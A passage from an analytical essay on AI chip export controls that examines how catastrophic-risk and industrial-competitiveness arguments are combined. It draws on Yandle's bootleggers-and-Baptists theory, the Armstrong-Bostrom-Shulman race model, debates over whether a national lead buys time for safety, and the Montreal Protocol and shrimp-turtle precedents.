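# Catastrophic-risk arguments joined to industrial protectionism in AI policy

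## What is being joined, and why coalitions join it

Governments restrict the chips, software and know-how behind artificial intelligence, and people who defend the restrictions often argue both that they make a catastrophe less likely and that they help domestic industry. In September 2025 Brad Carson and Oren Cass both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Congress* (2025), which urged US senators to support a chip export bill that would have made chip sellers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Carson's organisation campaigns for AI safeguards, and Cass's, American Compass, is a think tank that favours industrial policy.

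Bundling means defending one measure with both a catastrophic-risk rationale and a national-competitiveness rationale. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass harm, either because someone misuses it (to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, say, or to attack computer networks) or because people lose control of it. The competitiveness rationale concerns which country's firms sell most, whose laboratories are ahead and whose armed forces get the better tools. It overlaps with protectionism, which is policy that favours domestic firms or buyers over foreign ones. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) suggests that American limits on China's access to chips, data and capital might be described as "beggar thy neighbour" policies, the economist Joan Robinson's term in the 1930s for policies that benefit one nation at the expense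 of the rest.

Chip controls are an unusual form of protectionism because they take customers away from domestic sellers, whereas a steel tariff shelters domestic sellers. They are export controls, which are rules that a good may not go to certain foreign places or people without a government licence. Any gain goes to other domestic firms, namely those that buy the same chips and AI developers whose foreign rivals now have fewer. American companies are therefore on both sides. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips at issue, loses sales. Anthropic, which trains models and competes with Chinese developers, argued for stricter controls in May 2026, Axios reported.

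### Where the two rationales agree and where they part

Denying advanced chips to a rival serves both purposes, at least in theory. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes a great deal of computing power, which these chips supply. People worried about catastrophe can argue that fewer chips in China means fewer developers who could build something dangerous beyond the reach of American safeguards, and some add that an American lead gives more time for safety work. The same control can appeal to people worried about industry or military strength because it holds back a competitor. David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, grouped the benefits together when he told a Senate committee that export controls help preserve America's "technological, economic, and national-security advantages".

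Both arguments weaken if denying China hardware does not work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further.

Industrial strategists and people worried about catastrophe disagree about who else should get chips. The strategists see only benefits in selling more to allies, because the sales bring revenue and foreign customers who build on American hardware. Those worried about catastrophe want conditions on the sales, because each new cluster is another place where a thief could copy a model or a user could do harm with it. Sales to China divided the competitiveness camp itself. When the Trump administration reversed course on some chips in 2025, former officials from Trump's first term protested in a letter that the move endangered the country's "economic and military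 edge" (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2025). The administration also argued from competitiveness. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, said that controlled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

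The two arguments differ most over American laboratories. If frontier AI could kill on a large scale, a model trained in California needs watching as much as one trained in Hangzhou, which is a reason for safety tests or delays at home. On the competitiveness view, those measures hold American companies back. An article in Lawfare classes as a fallacy a belief it finds common in Washington, that China is unwilling or unable to regulate its AI industry and that American rules would therefore only slow American industry down.

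### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gave economists a name for alliances between people who want the same rule for different reasons. The idea came from his work in the late 1970s reviewing costly draft regulations for the US government. He expected the affected industries to welcome his objections and was puzzled to find that some of their representatives were afraid he would succeed. His example was the Sunday closing law, which shuts bars and liquor stores one day a week. Baptists lobby for it on moral grounds, and bootleggers like it because it closes their legal competitors. Regulators are also content because the law is easy to administer.

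Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle made the stronger claim that durable social regulation appears when two quite different groups both demand it. The Baptists supply a moral case that a politician can repeat in public, while the bootleggers supply money, organisation and, where they employ many people, votes, and neither contribution is enough alone.

The theory's implications for drafting are its most helpful part for reading a bill. Bootleggers care about a rule's details more than its principle. They will back a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking, because they want less competition without reducing demand. Yandle's best case is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that cleans the exhaust, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal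 in the eastern states celebrated along with most environmental groups, while miners of cleaner western coal lost the advantage their product should have given them. From cases like this Yandle derived a list of clues: rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, stricter terms for newcomers than for existing plants, and grandfather clauses. He expected the moral group to keep policing the rule afterwards, at no charge to the firms that profit.

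Applied to chips, the theory implies rules that sort buyers by nationality, or by place in the queue, more carefully than they sort uses by danger. The BIS rule of January 2026 on the H200 shows a trace of this. Exporters must show, among other things, that the chip is already on sale in the United States and that supply is sufficient, according to Global Sanctions' *US amends China semiconductor export licensing procedure* (2026). Those conditions protect American customers but do not make a chip in China less dangerous.

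The theory has weaknesses. Yandle half-admits one when he remarks that, once he has explained the idea, bootleggers and Baptists turn up everywhere, since a pattern that fits every case does not help much in telling cases apart. The 1983 article also leaves out voters, as Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out. The two roles can overlap, too. Yandle himself found companies making the moral argument themselves in the climate debates of the 1990s, and an AI developer that warns of catastrophe while competing with Chinese firms is hard to place in either group. Susan Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) adds that the moral arguments that win can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. This matters for AI because national security is also a moral appeal, so advocates of industry may find that they do not need the safety campaigners.

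### Securitisation

While Yandle explains who supports a rule, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others of the "Copenhagen School" of security studies asked how an issue leaves ordinary politics. They called this process securitisation. Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts this, and measures that would normally be unacceptable become legitimate. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress that an issue can be securitised whether or not the threat is real.

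The word "existential" can describe a threat to the nation or to humanity as a whole. Theorists call the second framing macrosecuritisation. Fortune (2026) reported that executives and lawmakers at a Washington conference in March 2026 agreed that the AI race had become an existential battle, and that Senator Rick Scott framed winning it as a matter of life and death. Researchers who speak of existential risk from AI, however, mean a danger that Americans and Chinese would share.

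Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, then counted which themes occurred together. "Catastrophic" appeared with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization", while "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. The sample is small, and they both chose and coded the texts themselves, but the wide gap suggests that talk of catastrophe and talk of an enemy usually lead to different remedies, which bundling combines in one text.

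The meaning of "safety" varies just as much between countries. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words were most closely associated with it in official documents from 2023 to 2025. The closest was "health" in the European Union's texts, "robustness" in American ones, and "stability" in Chinese ones, where a single word (*anquan*) covers both safety and security. Part of this difference is probably drafting habit, since "health, safety and fundamental rights" is a stock phrase of the EU's AI Act. Still, two governments could sign the same statement on AI safety and mean quite different things by it.

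### The American machinery

US law joined security to competitiveness before anyone applied it to AI. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 to govern dual-use goods, which are commercial items with military or similarly dangerous applications. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles these goods, while the State Department handles weapons and the Treasury handles sanctions. The act's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, includes both controlling items for use in weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure and strengthening the defence industrial base. Under that policy, national security requires American leadership in technology, with firms that are "competitive in global markets". Officials must keep evaluating how their controls affect that leadership,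 and they may use the authority only to further all the listed objectives.

Even an official who wanted a chip control purely to prevent catastrophe would therefore have to write about competitiveness. A mention of industry in a rule's preamble is, by itself, poor evidence that industry shaped the rule.

The mixture predates 2018. A review in Phenomenal World of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of export controls describes the Export Control Act of 1949 as a programme for short supply, foreign policy and national security, "largely in that order". A dispute over edible fats and oils nearly killed the Act. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) says Congress and the executive have grappled for decades with how to balance security and export competitiveness.

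BIS keeps a list of controlled items and decides which exports need a licence. The U.S. Code allows it to attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. BIS can also tell a single company that it now needs a licence, without first amending the published rules. Another rule extends BIS's authority to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which is essential because Taiwanese plants make Nvidia's best chips. American Action Forum traces the spread of controls from chips to chipmaking equipment, then to cloud computing and, in 2026, to AI models.

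Export controls sort chips largely by a performance threshold. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 manages about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800. In January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review of applications to ship chips to China if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. For more powerful chips, officials will in most circumstances keep a presumption of denial (Covington, 2026). The notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify for case-by-case review. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the limit, so officials appear to have set the limit to fit existing products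 rather than a particular level of danger.

The presumption of denial covers China, Macau and "Country Group D:5", the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo. It depends on ownership as well as location, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. Bills in Congress tend to use the term "countries of concern" for much the same group, but each bill has its own definition.

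Export controls restrict goods leaving the country, while Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president put tariffs on imports that threaten to impair national security, after an investigation by the Commerce Department. Both became part of the policy on H200 chips. In December 2025, President Trump announced that sales to China could go ahead in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, and JD Supra discusses the subsequent licensing rule together with a Section 232 action on semiconductors. The U.S. Code forbids any fee for considering an export licence, but a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China offered another way to collect the money.

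Congress often legislates on these matters through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so sponsors attach measures that might never get a vote of their own. The Export Control Reform Act became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2019. Negotiators from the two chambers settle the final text and can drop an attached measure without a separate vote. A measure that becomes law binds the executive until Congress changes it. BIS can rewrite its rules far more quickly, and Cremean finds that courts uphold agency decisions on exports.

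### Four questions for every case

When people defend a measure on both safety and competitiveness grounds, it is an open question whether the competitiveness argument helped it pass. The best evidence would be a near-identical bill that failed when its sponsors argued from safety alone, or legislators who changed their votes and said why. A long list of endorsements is weaker evidence, since groups also endorse bills that are going to pass anyway. An assessment should also count opponents, because a clause that wins over American chip buyers may turn the chip seller's lobbyists against the whole bill. The effect is hard to judge for NDAA riders, because legislators may vote for the defence budget without supporting a given section.

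A measure can pass and still fit the safety aim badly. Fit can be judged mostly from the text, by asking whether someone who cared only about catastrophe would have written each clause. Exemptions, thresholds and enforcement budgets are useful evidence, though later data on where the chips went are better. One contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Export Control as National Security Policy* (2023), a scholar at Yale Law School, objects to export control itself as a poor fit, since it pursues safety "not by restricting its harmful use but by restricting its users". That may be too harsh for chips, because a regulator can rarely see what a data centre abroad is computing and may have only the buyer's identity to go on. The objection is stronger against a rule based on nationality where officials could have checked the use.

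Dates, amendments and the number of licences granted can largely show how durable a rule is. Yandle's theory predicts that a rule with both kinds of backer should last until a shock upsets the bargain, such as new technology, a change in costs, new information or a reorganised agency. In chips, such shocks come every year or two. The reasons officials give for a reversal matter as much as its date. BIS justified its looser policy of January 2026 as necessary to secure the benefits of "U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", which is also what defenders of strict controls say they are protecting. A control justified by leadership is vulnerable to reversal whenever officials change their minds about how to keep that leadership.

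It is hardest to tell how a measure affects trust in safety arguments and racing between countries. Useful evidence on trust would be surveys, negotiating positions, or statements in which foreign officials dismiss a safety claim as commercially motivated, preferably from both before and after the measure. Aaronson argues that discriminatory AI policies could reduce trust among nations over time, but this is a forecast based on economics and governance research, and nobody has yet measured the effect. Racing should show up in state spending on domestic chips, in release dates, and in safety tests that developers cut short, but it is difficult to attribute these to a particular measure. The Chinese government published its plan to build a national AI industry in 2017, five years before the American chip controls of 2022, so Chinese spending after a control is not enough to show that the control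 caused it.

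## Whether a national lead buys time for safety

One argument lets the same person defend chip controls on grounds of both safety and national advantage. The argument is that whoever builds very powerful AI first will face hard safety problems, which take time to solve. A country whose nearest rival is two years behind can use some of that time to work on safety, but with a two-month lead, almost any pause would let the rival overtake it. So if the front-runner is also the more careful country, widening its lead lowers the chance of catastrophe and also helps its firms and armed forces.

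### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument most fully in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He expects AI systems to start doing AI research and to improve very quickly, which he calls an intelligence explosion. He thinks developers may need to slow down at some point during it. They might delay by six months to gain more assurance that a system is safe, or move much of their computing power to alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. He argues that a "healthy lead" of about two years would let the United States "cash in" part of it to do this, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

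He calls the alternative, a safety treaty, fanciful. In his account, the arms control of the 1980s was stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building some more. But if a few months' lead in AI gave decisive military superiority, he argues, a country could gain that superiority by breaking the treaty with a secret crash programme. He therefore places the negotiation near the end of the race, once China can see that it will lose. Washington would then offer non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

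Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy, which he called an "entente", in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use military superiority as leverage and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. The offer is modelled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme of help with civilian nuclear technology. Under this plan, even the adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the bargain than continuing to compete. The physicist Max Tegmark quoted Amodei's description of the strategy at length in a reply, *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

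Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the performance of American ones at lower cost. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made chip controls more important. If China could get millions of chips, he wrote, both countries would have extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and capital to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. He added that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that this argument leaves readers to choose between domination by an American AI and by a Chinese one.

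Amodei's DeepSeek essay supports the safety argument less than people might expect from the head of a company that talks so much about safety. It concerns the military balance and does not mention time for safety research. Amodei even suggests that the leading country could use its best models to build better ones sooner, which would not slow development down.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) comes closer to a complete version. Members of a democratic coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Within the coalition, independent testers would examine frontier models for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and governments could block or reverse a release. The safety argument needs these domestic controls because a lead slows development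 only if someone has the power and the will to use it that way. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal has the same structure, with regulation at home, shared benefits, and restricted inputs for states that stay out.

The tests Amodei proposes would apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals, which counts in his favour given the company's commercial stake in chip controls. But a large developer can afford the testing more easily than a small one.

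### Tegmark's reply

Tegmark, whose group at MIT works on AI safety, thinks the entente is wrong about what the winner would get. He argues that people are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, than to knowing how to control it. The winner would then have a system that neither it nor anyone else could control. He calls this a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He adds that an American entente would virtually guarantee a Chinese effort to match it, and that both sides would then cut corners.

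His alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals. Each country would adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its makers could give quantitative guarantees, much as jet engine makers must quantify failure rates. Once the US and China had such rules, they would have reason to harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

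This answers Aschenbrenner only if both governments agree that nobody can control AGI yet. A government that thought its own scientists had solved the problem, or were about to, would be tempted to exempt its own project, and cheating would again be a problem.

A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the crux is how bad loss of control would be compared with permanent authoritarian rule. People will run large risks to prevent a Chinese victory if they think it would be about as bad as an AI disaster, but not if they think it would be bad but survivable. Theorists who model technology races call the relative badness of a rival's victory "enmity".

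### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so a team values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* = 0 and considers it as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

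Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by *L*. The leader picks a safety level *s*, and the follower then has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by dropping precautions. To make up the gap, its own safety must fall to just below *s* − *L*, and that is also what winning is then worth to it.

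The follower is indifferent when *s* − *L* = *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* = *L*/*e*. If the leader took more precautions than this, the follower would gain by overtaking it. The leader can therefore raise its safety level only to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth the same to the follower, 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%, even though both teams' capabilities are unchanged.

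A chip control that works slows the follower and so widens the lead. Aschenbrenner is right, in this model, that a wider lead allows more safety if nothing else changes. But the control may also make the follower more hostile, and safety depends on the ratio:

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Control widens the lead by a fifth | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 28% |
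| The same control also raises enmity by half | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 52% |

A control that raises enmity by a larger proportion than it widens the lead therefore makes a disaster more likely, unless the lead still exceeds enmity afterwards. In that case, the leader can choose complete safety despite the added hostility, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner hopes a healthy lead would allow.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. If America is ahead, the relevant enmity is how much Beijing would mind an American victory, which is probably the quantity most sensitive to American talk of lasting dominance. Nobody has measured it, so it is unknown whether the chip controls so far have raised or lowered the ratio of America's lead to Beijing's enmity.

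In the model, if capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities face an average disaster risk of 67%, and five such teams face 83%. Chip controls that removed some developers from the race altogether would therefore lower the risk. Knowing capabilities raises it. Two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, face a risk of only 50%, because neither can see how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, and chip controls make each of these harder.

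### How a leader might spend its lead

In this model the leader always uses its advantage for safety, since it gains nothing by winning by a larger margin. A real company can instead use its lead to release a stronger product sooner, and a government can use it to extend its military superiority. Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead to provide both a decisive military advantage and time for alignment, but every month of pause shortens the lead that the military advantage depends on.

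*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat a safety regime as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about alignment. The paper says he also assumed that China would not start a preventive war as it fell behind. It also argues that an American monopoly on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could empower a dictator inside the United States. A lead could still create an opportunity to work on safety, but these objections make it much less likely that anyone would use it.

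An American laboratory that is a year ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only weeks ahead of another American laboratory, and the second gap determines whether it can pause alone. A national lead therefore gives time for safety work only if the leading companies can stop together, through a binding rule or an agreement among themselves. The power to block releases in Amodei's 2026 proposal would be one way to do this. A government that tightens chip controls but refuses any such power widens the lead without giving anyone a way to use it for safety.

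Spying may also shrink the lead. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord drew this conclusion from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord thinks that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would get out, and rivals would stay close enough behind to leave very little time for safety work. He therefore rejects plans that put off safety research until powerful AI is nearly ready. Aschenbrenner likewise thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their algorithms or even finished models, and he wanted it fixed urgently. On that view, chip controls protect only part of the lead.

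How a country gets ahead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) borrows a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as the level of capability it can handle safely (its safety range) stays above the level it has reached (its capability frontier). Racing moves the frontier faster, so researchers spend less time with systems at each level and know less about safety when they reach the next. This is a strong objection to getting ahead by "scaling quickly", which is half of the entente. The objection is weaker against getting ahead by slowing China, as long as the chips denied to China don't let American laboratories train bigger models sooner.

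Someone who favours speed could answer that a long approach to AGI is itself dangerous. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the race or from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives.

### Later models

Armstrong and colleagues fixed each team's capability in advance, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) lets knowledge grow over time, partly by chance, so a laggard can catch up with or overtake the leader. In each period a player can wait, build the most capable version of the technology it knows how to make, or build a weaker version it understands better. Hatz picks out two of the paper's findings. The first is that closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous, which supports the case for a lead. The second is that investment in safety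 can increase the total risk, because a player that thinks an immature system has become safer may deploy it earlier. A leader could spend its lead on safety research, as Aschenbrenner recommends, and then lose the benefit by deploying sooner.

In *Information Hazards in AI Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reconsider what rivals should know about each other. Players in their model divide resources between performance and safety. Information about a rival's capability affects that choice in several ways, so Armstrong and colleagues' general warning against information may be too simple. They also mention the argument that states have rarely used biological weapons partly because the user might be infected too. If this is right, danger to itself can restrain a state even under a weak treaty.

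Two models from 2025 give more pessimistic results. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), players set restrictions on a risky technology and then compete with it, and tighter restrictions make it both safer and less powerful. Whenever the players settle on definite choices, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if some care much more about catastrophe than others. That counts against relying on the more careful country, since competition would push its standards to its rival's level. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a catastrophe that would hit both countries whoever deployed AGI first. The harm cancels out when each government compares racing with waiting, leaving only the fear of coming second, so both race however large the catastrophe might be. This seems to require that waiting does little to reduce the danger, which Aschenbrenner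 and Tegmark would both dispute.

An AI catastrophe may not harm everyone equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model by Armstrong and colleagues gives all teams a payoff of zero in a disaster. That assumption is reasonable for an AI that escapes human control altogether, but less so for a failed military system that mainly harms the country using it. That country would have a stronger reason to be careful than the model assumes.

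The most useful of these papers for judging the entente is probably *IAEA Solution* (2022), which is about when a leader can trade technology for restraint. Such bargains can hold even if neither side can verify compliance, and sometimes where paying off the laggard would fail. But they depend on the size of the lead, which in some conditions must be neither too small nor too large. Amodei's coalition and Aschenbrenner's final offer to China both rely on such a bargain, and both men write as though a bigger lead could only make it easier to strike.

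The nuclear record is also less encouraging than Aschenbrenner suggests when he credits American leadership with the non-proliferation regime. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, when it alone had the bomb. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other, by which time the American lead had gone.

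All these models take their assumptions from theory, and nobody has fitted one to data on American and Chinese laboratories. They can show how a wider lead might reduce safety, but not that it does.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

In the models, the players are in a race from the start. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the language of an AI race could do harm even if no race existed. American officials and companies announce a contest for permanent supremacy, Chinese leaders conclude that they must not lose it, and their response then seems to prove the Americans right. Scholars of international relations call the general pattern a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened.

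*Against Aschenbrenner* calls the narrative of *Situational Awareness* "performative", arguing that it helps to bring about the dangerous world it describes. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes the same complaint about Amodei's emphasis on hostility towards China.

Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Given the H200 sales, Washington has not consistently acted as if it believed the story. They warn that China may feel forced to race if the story takes hold.

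Defenders of the lead reply that the rivalry exists however people describe it, since China and the United States were already at odds over Taiwan, arms and industry. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to notice what AI can do from the products, revenues and enormous data centres, even if no American writes about it. If he is right, softening its rhetoric would gain the United States little and might lead it to neglect its defences. Public statements are also weak evidence about a government that could run a secret programme.

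The reply is convincing about rivalry in general, but it does not settle whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. American talk of a race could do the most damage by influencing that decision. It changes little if Beijing has already decided to race, but otherwise it could prompt Beijing to start, and so shrink the US lead that the controls are supposed to protect.

Rendall and colleagues recommend giving rivals the results of safety research, which might work in either case, since no state gains if another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz also reviews, found that sharing more complex technologies required close technical contact and a high degree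 of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

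## Ozone, shrimp and steel: protection joined to public purposes before AI

Most of the AI measures are too recent to judge, but enough time has passed to judge three older policies that also joined a public purpose to a commercial one. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with the support of the chemicals' largest producer. A 1989 American law keeps out shrimp from countries whose trawlers drown sea turtles, which also spares American shrimpers some competition. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on steel and aluminium, citing national security.

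### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company resisted regulation for a decade. In 1975 it warned that industries connected with CFCs were worth $8 billion a year and employed more than 200,000 Americans.

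By the time DuPont changed its mind, CFCs had become a poor business. The United States had banned them in most aerosols in the 1970s while Europe had not, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market as a result. The producers had too many factories, and CFC prices had only kept pace with inflation for more than a decade. The likely substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few firms had the engineering skill to make them. But customers had no reason to pay that much while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

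The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 made regulation much more likely. DuPont's scientists modelled the effect of growing CFC production and concluded that it would cause significant ozone loss, and in September 1986 the company endorsed international limits. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre (2000) argues that American producers also had a competitive motive, because they thought strict rules at home were inevitable and preferred a treaty that would bind their foreign rivals too.

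DuPont gave Congress a different account in 2007, saying that the scientific consensus had led it to commit in 1988 to a complete phase-out. The timing fits, since its managers decided within a week of a major scientific report. But Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect already chosen substitutes in 1986. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the evidence of harm also made regulation likely and so made substitutes worth developing. According to DeSombre, DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, so it did not have them ready, contrary to a common assumption. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) puts its spending on the search at over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

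The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and later had to ban imports of products containing them. This protected members' factories from competitors who ignored the limits. But a country that refused to sign could still be exempted from the import bans if it supplied data showing that it fully complied with the limits and the members agreed that it did.

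Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says that members never had to impose the trade restrictions because the threat was enough. DeSombre gives the threat less credit, because China and India could make their own CFCs and did not fear losing access to members' supplies. Both stayed out at first and joined after the 1990 London amendments set up a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries paid poorer ones to convert their factories. The threat seems to have worked on countries that needed to buy the chemicals, but those able to make them wanted financial help to convert.

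DuPont's interests weakened the treaty in places. The company wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while American regulators and environmental groups wanted ten. The 1987 text required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. It also left out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone than CFCs and which DuPont planned to sell as substitutes. Falkner reports that industry and officials largely ignored warnings from as early as 1988 that the leading HCFC might be unacceptable.

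Governments later corrected much of this. A two-thirds vote of the members could speed up the schedule for everyone, and the members moved the complete phase-out of the main CFCs in rich countries forward to 1996. The US Congress taxed producers' windfall profits in 1990 and limited HCFCs over DuPont's objections. China applied for money to convert one plant making halons, which also destroy ozone, while it was building other halon plants. The fund's committee responded by ending payments for such projects. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, but *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the treaty with ending 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

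Commercial interest helped the CFC phase-out because DuPont could profit from substitutes only if customers gave up CFCs. By 1991 it had already invested in substitutes and was urging the US government to speed up the phase-out. By contrast, an American company that gets priority access to AI chips profits whether or not anyone becomes safer.

The comparison with AI also fails in other ways. DuPont could sell a replacement for the CFCs it made, but Nvidia has no harmless substitute to offer Chinese customers whose orders Washington blocks. CFCs damage ozone whoever releases them, whereas the same chip can train a dangerous model or sort medical scans. Scientists could also test the ozone theory, and within weeks of the signing, scientists using aircraft over Antarctica had found chlorine monoxide, strong evidence that chlorine compounds were causing the loss. No instrument can measure how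 much a shipment of chips changes the chance of an AI catastrophe. DeSombre warns against drawing easy lessons from Montreal, because the chemicals were few and the countries most worried about ozone loss were also the most responsible for it.

### Shrimp and sea turtles

Sea turtles drown in the nets of shrimp trawlers. From 1987 American rules required trawlers in certain areas to limit how long they towed or to fit turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape through an opening in the net. Many shrimpers in the Gulf of Mexico hated the devices, and in the summer of 1989 some blocked shipping channels in protest. Later that year Congress passed Section 609, which bans shrimp imports from countries without a turtle programme "comparable" to the American one (Chang 2005, *Environmental Trade Measures, the Shrimp-Turtle Rulings, and the Ordinary Meaning*).

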